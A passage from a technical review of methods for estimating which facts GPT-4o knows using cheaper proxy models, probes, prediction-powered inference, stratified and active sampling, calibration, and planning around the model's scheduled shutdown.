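1. **Check the task.** The software takes a sample of prompts on which both models give the same answer and makes explanations from each model. It scores every explanation by how accurately it predicts the target's answers to altered prompts. For prompt i, it computes d_i = q_proxy − 0.9 q_own, where q_proxy and q_own are the scores of the proxy's explanation and the target's own. The proxy passes if a 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above zero, using at most 50 prompts.
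2. **Check each prompt.** The software asks both models the actual question. If the answers match, it uses the proxy's explanation. If they differ, it pays for an explanation from the target.

On MMLU, explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered prompts with 80.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for explanations from GPT-4o itself. The threshold, 90% of GPT-4o's own score, is 79.2%, so the proxy exceeds it by only 1.6 points.

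The first check stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, which gives an unsuitable proxy many chances to pass by luck. This seems to do little harm in practice, since nearly 99% of the proxies that passed met the threshold. For GPT-4o, the method cut the cost of explanations by about 90%, after counting the checks and the prompts where it fell back on GPT-4o.

The second check matters most on hard subjects. For high school chemistry, explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's behavior with 58.6% accuracy on all questions and 73.4% on those where the models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations scored 80.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that questions requiring precise calculation expose small differences in ability.

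The proxy's explanations were also useful for finding misleading examples in prompts. The researchers added such examples to GPT-4o's prompts for a sentiment test, then tried different ways of choosing which examples to remove. Accuracy was 94.0% when they used the proxy's explanations, 94.2% when they used GPT-4o's own, and 87.1% when they removed examples at random.

These results are consistent with the moderate attribution fidelity in *Surrogate Fidelity*, because Liu and colleagues measure whether an explanation predicts the target's answers, which is easier than matching the size and direction of every effect. If 85% of the altered prompts left GPT-4o's answer unchanged, an explanation that always predicted the original answer would score 85% without identifying anything that influenced the answer. Screen-and-apply also sets aside the prompts on which the models disagree. Chlenski and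 colleagues found that a similar filter, keeping only the prompts that both models answered correctly, raised attribution fidelity from 0.451 to 0.586.

### What a high fidelity score can miss

A proxy can match most of a model's behavior and still lack what makes that model better than a simpler one. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) shows this with a small neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. He trained one linear model to copy the network's predictions and another to predict the costs directly.

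| Model | R² with the network's predictions | R² with the actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | – | 0.78 |
| Linear model trained to copy the network | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The copy explains 92% of the variation in the network's output, but it predicts the costs less accurately than a linear model built without the network. The unexplained 8% includes much of what the network had learned beyond a linear relationship.

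In a second experiment, on house prices, the copy's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in the middle range of incomes and in the top tenth, which the network had not seen in training. Despite similar fidelity, the copy predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the top tenth.

Eshbaugh studied small networks that predict numbers, so his figures aren't direct evidence about language models. But a probe that mainly captures shared difficulty carries a similar risk, because the small part it misses could contain most of what is specific to GPT-4o.

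### From reading to recall

BoolQ is a poor test of stored knowledge. Chlenski and colleagues instruct the model to answer from the passage, so it can succeed by reading carefully, even if it has never seen the fact before. Sharma and colleagues give GPT-4o no passage when they ask it about Mass Mental, so it has to rely on what it retained from training.

The log-odds formula and prediction fidelity apply equally well to questions without a passage. A researcher could give Llama and GPT-4o the same sentences from DBP100k and correlate their log-odds. Here too, the correlation should be calculated separately for true and false items, especially where researchers add false statements to a collection of facts.

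Attributions are harder to carry over from one model to another. Without "Stevie Salas", the sentence about Mass Mental contains no claim for a model to judge. Two models would probably both react strongly to the removal, just as every model in the BoolQ experiment reacted when the question was removed. Replacing the name with another guitarist's would be a better test, but it would show only that both models respond to the name, not where either stores the fact.

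The 0.451 figure shouldn't be used to estimate agreement on recall tasks either. Agreement could well be lower there, because each model relies on its own training, whereas BoolQ gives both models the same evidence.

Experiments on open models suggest that model families can differ in how they recall facts internally. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared two parts of each layer: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. For each model, they took 100 facts that it completed correctly and added noise to the subject's name to impair recall. They then restored one part of one layer to its original state and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

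In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring the MLPs in early layers had a large effect. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the early attention layers had an especially large effect. The evidence for Qwen is less consistent than for the others, because disabling attention in a second experiment made little difference. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of that method. A third experiment, which completely blocked each part's output, again pointed to attention.

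All of these models could supply the facts, so their answers alone would not have revealed the difference. The models are small, and the GPT models in the study are old and open, so their results may not hold for GPT-4o. Running the same experiment on GPT-4o would require overwriting its hidden states, which no public interface allows.

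## From a few hundred queries to an estimate for a million facts

A researcher who has collected several hundred labels from GPT-4o may want to know what share of the whole collection the model knows, or whether it knows each fact, including the one about Mass Mental. The share is much easier to estimate. Even when verdicts on individual facts are wrong, errors in opposite directions cancel out in the share, and the researcher can use the labeled sample to estimate roughly how much error is left.

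Estimating the total doesn't strictly require a proxy. If GPT-4o knows 66% of 700 facts drawn at random, the standard error is

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 700) = 0.018

which gives a 95% confidence interval of 66% ± 3.5 points. The interval would be almost the same for a hundred thousand facts as for a hundred million, because its width depends on the size of the sample.

A proxy can narrow this interval, but counting the facts it labels as known is a poor way to estimate the total. Suppose a hypothetical probe has an AUC of 78%, its scores for known and unknown facts form two bell curves of equal width, and the target knows 66% of the facts. At the most accurate cutoff, 74% of the probe's labels are right, so it mislabels about 260,000 facts in a million. It also labels 76% of the facts as known, ten points too many, because it gives most doubtful facts the more common label. A probe that gives every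 fact that label, as several of the PEEK probes seem to have done, would produce an estimate of 100%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use such predictions without inheriting their bias. It takes the proxy's average prediction over all the facts and subtracts the proxy's average error on a labeled sample:

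estimate = average of f over all facts − average of (f − Y) over the labeled facts

Here f is the proxy's prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and Y is the label, 1 for "known" and 0 for "not known". Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". In this invented example, the labeled sample has 700 facts:

| | All facts | Labeled sample |
|---|---|---|
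| Average prediction | 60% | 58% |
| Share the target knows | to be estimated | 66% |

The proxy's predictions for the labeled facts are 8 points too low on average. Adding 8 points to its 60% average for the whole collection gives an estimate of 68%. Adjusting the sample's own figure of 66% gives the same result. The proxy's average is 2 points higher for the whole collection than for the sample, which suggests that the sample is slightly harder than average, so we add 2 points to the 66%.

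The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

for n labeled facts and N facts in the collection. An error that is the same for every fact adds nothing to Var(f − Y), so the proxy's 8-point bias does no harm. If its predictions are otherwise well scaled and have a correlation of 0.46 with the labels, the interval is 68% ± 3.1 points, compared with ± 3.5 points without the proxy.

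The difference between the proxy's two averages can also be used to check the sampling. With this correlation, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about 22 points, and the average for a random sample of 700 would typically be off by 0.8 points. A difference of at least 2 points would occur in about one in 70 random samples, so a researcher who saw one should recheck how the sample was drawn.

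A proxy that detects only which facts are hard for language models in general is good enough for this purpose. The correction comes from GPT-4o's own labels, so the estimate is about GPT-4o even if the proxy would make the same predictions for Claude.

### How many queries a proxy saves

A bad proxy can make the interval wider than it would be without one. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the proxy a weight λ:

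estimate = share known in the sample + λ × (average of f over all facts − average of f in the sample)

With λ = 0, the proxy has no effect. With λ = 1, the formula is the original one. In the example above, λ = 0.5 would give 67%. The weight that minimizes the variance is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f))

and with this weight the variance of the estimate becomes

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N))

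where ρ is the correlation between prediction and label. When the sample is one fact in a thousand, n/N is only 0.001, so the proxy cuts the variance by almost exactly ρ². A correlation of 0.46 cuts it by 21%, which saves about a fifth of the queries.

The next table converts AUCs into savings. It again assumes two bell curves of equal width and a target that knows 66% of the facts.

| Proxy's AUC | Correlation with the labels | Labels needed to match 700 without a proxy |
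|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.17 | 680 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 656 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 623 |
| 78% | 0.46 | 552 |
| 82% | 0.52 | 509 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 403 |

PEEK's best AUC for GPT-4o's direct answers on DBP100k, 82%, would reduce the number of labels needed by about a quarter if that result holds up. AUCs near 65%, as on YAGO310, would reduce it by about 6%. Asking 148 fewer yes/no questions would save only about two cents at GPT-4o's prices. The reduction is more useful with a careful test, such as Calderon and colleagues' full set of questions, which costs 23 cents per fact. Testing 148 fewer facts that way would save $34.

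Researchers should average the probe's probabilities rather than its yes/no verdicts. With the invented 78% probe, using verdicts with λ = 1 would make the variance 12% larger than using no proxy. The best weight for the verdicts, about 0.43, would instead make the variance 15% smaller, but using the probabilities could make it 21% smaller. Researchers have to estimate λ from the labeled sample, so the weighted estimate is guaranteed to be no worse than labels alone only for large samples.

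### The same labels cannot train and correct

The method requires a random sample of labeled facts from the collection and a proxy that has not been trained on those facts. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 560 training facts almost perfectly. Its measured error on those facts would be close to zero, so the correction would be too, and the interval would be far too narrow even if the probe predicted the other facts badly.

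Setting some labels aside avoids this but wastes most of the sample. With Sharma and colleagues' split, 0.1% of DBP100k leaves only about 70 test facts. Even with a correlation of 0.46, the interval from 70 facts would be about ±10 points, almost three times as wide as the interval from all 700 labels without a proxy.

Cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes better use of the labels. With ten groups, it works as follows:

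1. Divide the 700 labeled facts at random into ten groups of 70.
2. Train ten probes, each on nine of the groups.
3. Measure each probe's error on the group it has not seen.
4. Average the ten probes' predictions over the whole collection, and subtract the average error over all 700 facts.

Every label contributes to both training and correction, but no probe is corrected with facts it was trained on. Zrnic and Candès found this method consistently more powerful than setting some labels aside for training, and its intervals usually varied less from one run to the next.

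Another solution is to use a proxy that needs no labels from the target, such as Llama's confidence in its own answers. All 700 labels can then be used for the correction.

### Choosing which facts to ask about

Researchers can also reduce the error by choosing their questions better. Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups, such as relation types, and samples each group separately. If each group's share of the sample equals its share W of the collection, the variance is

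(1/n) Σ W p(1 − p)

where p is the share of the group's facts that the target knows. Suppose half the facts are of a type the target knows 90% of the time, and the other half are of a type it knows 42% of the time. The total is 66%, as before, but the variance is 26% lower than with a simple random sample. Asking 265 questions about the easier type and 435 about the harder one raises the saving to 30%, because answers about the harder type vary more. A small pilot sample can provide rough values of p.

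These savings overlap with those from a proxy. If the proxy mainly predicts which relation types are hard, it adds little once the sample is stratified by relation type.

Sharma and colleagues kept the relation types in proportion, but this is difficult with 470 types and a sample of about 700 facts. A type with 200 facts should contribute 0.2 of a fact to a 0.1% sample. If the software drops the type, it is missing from the estimate, and if the software includes one fact, the type counts five times as much as it should. Researchers can merge small types into larger groups or weight each answer by the number of facts it represents. GPT-4o's scores on the two DBP100k samples differed by 27 points, so a sampling problem could easily affect the estimate more than a proxy that narrows the interval by less than half a point on each side.

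A sample large enough to estimate how much the model knows overall may be too small to show where its gaps are. YAGO310 has 37 relation types. If they were equally common, a 0.1% sample would have about 29 facts of each, and the margin of error for each type would be roughly ±18 points. Reducing that to ±5 points for every type would take about 14,000 questions, which would cost about $2 at GPT-4o's prices.

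### Active testing

Active testing uses a surrogate model to help choose individual questions. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate repeatedly as labels came in. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to use the method with large models by putting a few labeled examples in the surrogate's prompt once and making no further updates.

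Active testing usually assumes that correct answers are expensive. With DBP100k, the correct answers are known and the calls to the target are the expense. Berrada and colleagues describe a version for this situation, in which the software picks a fact with probability proportional to

−log P(correct answer)

where P is the surrogate's probability. If Llama gives a true statement a 90% probability of being true, the value is 0.105. If Llama gives it 20%, the value is 1.609, and the software is about 15 times as likely to pick it.

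A plain average of the answers would then make the target look too ignorant, because the sample contains too many hard facts. To correct for this, the m-th of M answers gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which the software picked that fact from those remaining. When the collection is much larger than the sample, v is close to 1/(Nq), so a fact that is 15 times as likely to be picked counts one fifteenth as much. The weighted average is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor.

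In tests on text classification, such as sentiment and hate speech, the method reduced the squared error by an average of 32% compared with random sampling, which is equivalent to needing about a third fewer labels. Llama 2 7B worked as a surrogate for Llama 2 70B, and Gemma 3 4B also worked for Llama models. Correct labels were the main expense in these tests, so the saving may be different for a collection with known answers.

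The method did badly in one case, where a 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose questions from a sentiment dataset with many wrong labels. DBP100k could cause similar trouble. A good surrogate would give "Biddeford is a type of city" a low probability of being true, so the software would be especially likely to pick that sentence and others like it. The weights would prevent bias, but many of the chosen questions would be about errors in the collection.

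Facts that the surrogate wrongly rates as easy are another risk, because the software rarely picks them but gives the answer a very large weight when it does. Choosing half the questions purely at random limits the weights to about 2. The reported uncertainty may also be too low, since the approximate 95% intervals that Berrada and colleagues calculated from single runs contained the true value 88% of the time.

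### New kinds of questions

An estimate for DBP100k may not hold for other material, because probes often do worse on material that differs from what they were trained on, even when they can read the target's hidden states. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, using Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with nine collections of medical questions and five of reading comprehension questions. Their probes read the hidden state just before the model answers and predict whether the answer will be wrong. The table shows average AUCs.

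| Test questions | Trained on medical questions | Trained on reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| From the same collection | 62.4% | 75.9% |
| From another collection of the same kind | 55.8% | 70.9% |
| Of the other kind | 50.0% | 48.9% |

Among the 72 pairs of medical collections, AUCs after transfer ranged from 38% to 81%, so a researcher can't assume that a probe's AUC will fall by the average amount.

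Training on eight medical collections and testing on the ninth raised the average AUC from 55.8% to 62.7%. Using only 250 of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state raised it to 68.9%. But 250 numbers chosen at random gave 67.8%, so most of the second gain came from having fewer weights to fit. The number of weights also matters for a probe trained on a few hundred labels from GPT-4o.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit from varied training data in *The Confidence Manifold*. Probes trained on a single dataset had AUCs of 39% to 66% on others, while training on several datasets together gave 73% to 91% in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. However, these probes judge whether an answer already in the text is correct, which is a different task from predicting whether the model will get a question right. The results from Jafar and colleagues are therefore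 the better guide to what a proxy for GPT-4o might lose.

A few labels from the new collection help much more in estimating the total than in predicting single facts. When Jafar and colleagues added 50 labeled questions from the new medical collection to the training data, the average AUC rose only from 61.9% to 64.1%. Yet 50 random labels are enough to estimate the share of correct answers to within about 13 points. Prediction-powered inference also works with a proxy trained on other data, provided that the correction labels come from the new collection.

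### The same entities in training and test facts

A probe can also score well because the same people and places appear in both its training and test facts. If it has learned from two training facts that GPT-4o knows little about Stevie Salas, it may correctly predict whether GPT-4o knows the fact linking him to Mass Mental without learning anything that applies to other guitarists.

From the 0.1% sample to the 1% sample, the share of test entities that also appear in the training facts rises from 9% to 33% for YAGO310 but falls from 45% to 25% for DBP100k. A larger sample should increase this overlap, so the drop for DBP100k is another sign that its two samples differ in composition.

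The test score is a fair estimate for the rest of DBP100k if the test facts are a random sample of it, because their entities then overlap with the training facts about as much as the entities in the unqueried facts do. The overlap makes the score too optimistic for a collection about other people and places.

To estimate performance on such a collection, researchers can put all facts about a subject in either the training set or the test set. They can rarely do this for every entity, because places such as Japan connect thousands of otherwise unrelated facts. A reasonable compromise is to split by subject and report a separate score for test facts in which neither entity appeared in training.

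Near-duplicates cause the same problem when the names differ. Jafar and colleagues found 29 pairs of nearly identical questions in two of their medical collections, which draw on the same exam questions. To avoid this problem, Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split.

### Deciding about single facts

Using a probe to judge single facts requires calibrated outputs as well as a good ranking. A probe is calibrated if the target knows about 90% of the facts the probe scores at 0.9, about 70% of those it scores at 0.7, and so on. AUC doesn't measure calibration. Halving all of a calibrated probe's outputs would leave the AUC unchanged, but each probability would be half what it should be.

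A simple repair is to fit two numbers, a and b, to held-out labels and replace the probe's score s with

p = 1/(1 + e^−(as + b))

If the probe is overconfident, a will be below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, for example, an output of 99% becomes 91%. As long as a is positive, the ranking doesn't change.

Calibration doesn't carry over well to new material either. Across the nine medical collections, Gemma's error rate ranged from 6% to 72%. A probe calibrated on the easiest collection would greatly underestimate the error rate on the hardest, even if it ranked the questions perfectly.

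With calibrated outputs, the right threshold depends on the costs. In retrieval, suppose that fetching a document costs F, a wrong answer costs W, and the document always prevents the error. Skipping the document then makes sense only if (1 − p)W is less than F, or

p > 1 − F/W

At GPT-4o's prices, a 500-token document costs $0.00125. If a wrong answer costs 10 cents, the software should skip the document only when p is above 98.75%.

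Few facts reach such a threshold. The next table shows how many would with the invented probe from earlier, which has an AUC of 78% and is now assumed to be perfectly calibrated.

| Minimum output | Facts above it, per million | Share of those that the target knows |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 338,000 | 89% |
| 90% | 138,000 | 94% |
| 95% | 42,000 | 97% |
| 98.75% | 1,500 | 99% |

This probe would reduce the number of queries needed to estimate the total by a fifth, but the software could skip only about one document in 700. An operator whose errors do less harm or whose documents are longer could use a lower threshold and skip many more.

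Before relying on a threshold, an operator should test the target on a random sample of the facts above it. If the target knows all 240 facts in a sample, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate among all facts above the threshold is below about 1.25%. If the target misses even one of the 240, more tests are necessary.

### When the target changes

Labels describe the version of the model that gave the answers. OpenAI offers some models under dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which are meant to stay fixed. A name without a date can later point to a newer version, so the answers may change even if the researcher's software doesn't. In their paper, Sharma and colleagues call their target only GPT-4o, which could mean any of three dated versions.

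Asking about the same facts again is the best way to detect a change. Suppose 60 of 700 facts go from "known" to "not known" and 30 go the other way, so the share of known facts falls by 4.3 points. If the changes were random, the two counts would typically differ by about √90, or 9.5, so a difference of 30 is strong evidence of a real decline. Two separate samples of 700 facts could easily differ by 4.3 points by chance. Some answers also change when the model doesn't, so researchers should first measure how often that happens.

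As of early December 2026, developers can still query GPT-4o, but OpenAI lists January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for its two remaining dated versions, from August and November 2024. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, two of the most useful models for comparison, will shut down the same day. OpenAI posted the notice on October 14, three months ahead, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months' warning for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline.

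Other ways of accessing GPT-4o have already ended. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, developers lost access to the undated chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, and the original version from May 2024 was due to shut down on October 23. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but most outside researchers probably can't count on that.

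After GPT-4o is shut down, researchers can still use their saved labels to make an estimate for the collection those labels came from, but they would need new labels from GPT-4o to correct a proxy's predictions for a new collection.

Researchers who expect to need GPT-4o's answers could collect them now. One round of yes/no questions about every fact in DBP100k and YAGO310 would cost about $260. The saved answers would replace the proxy's predictions for those facts and could serve as a proxy for a later model. If their correlation with the later model's answers were 0.7, they would cut the number of new labels needed to estimate how many facts that model knows by about half.
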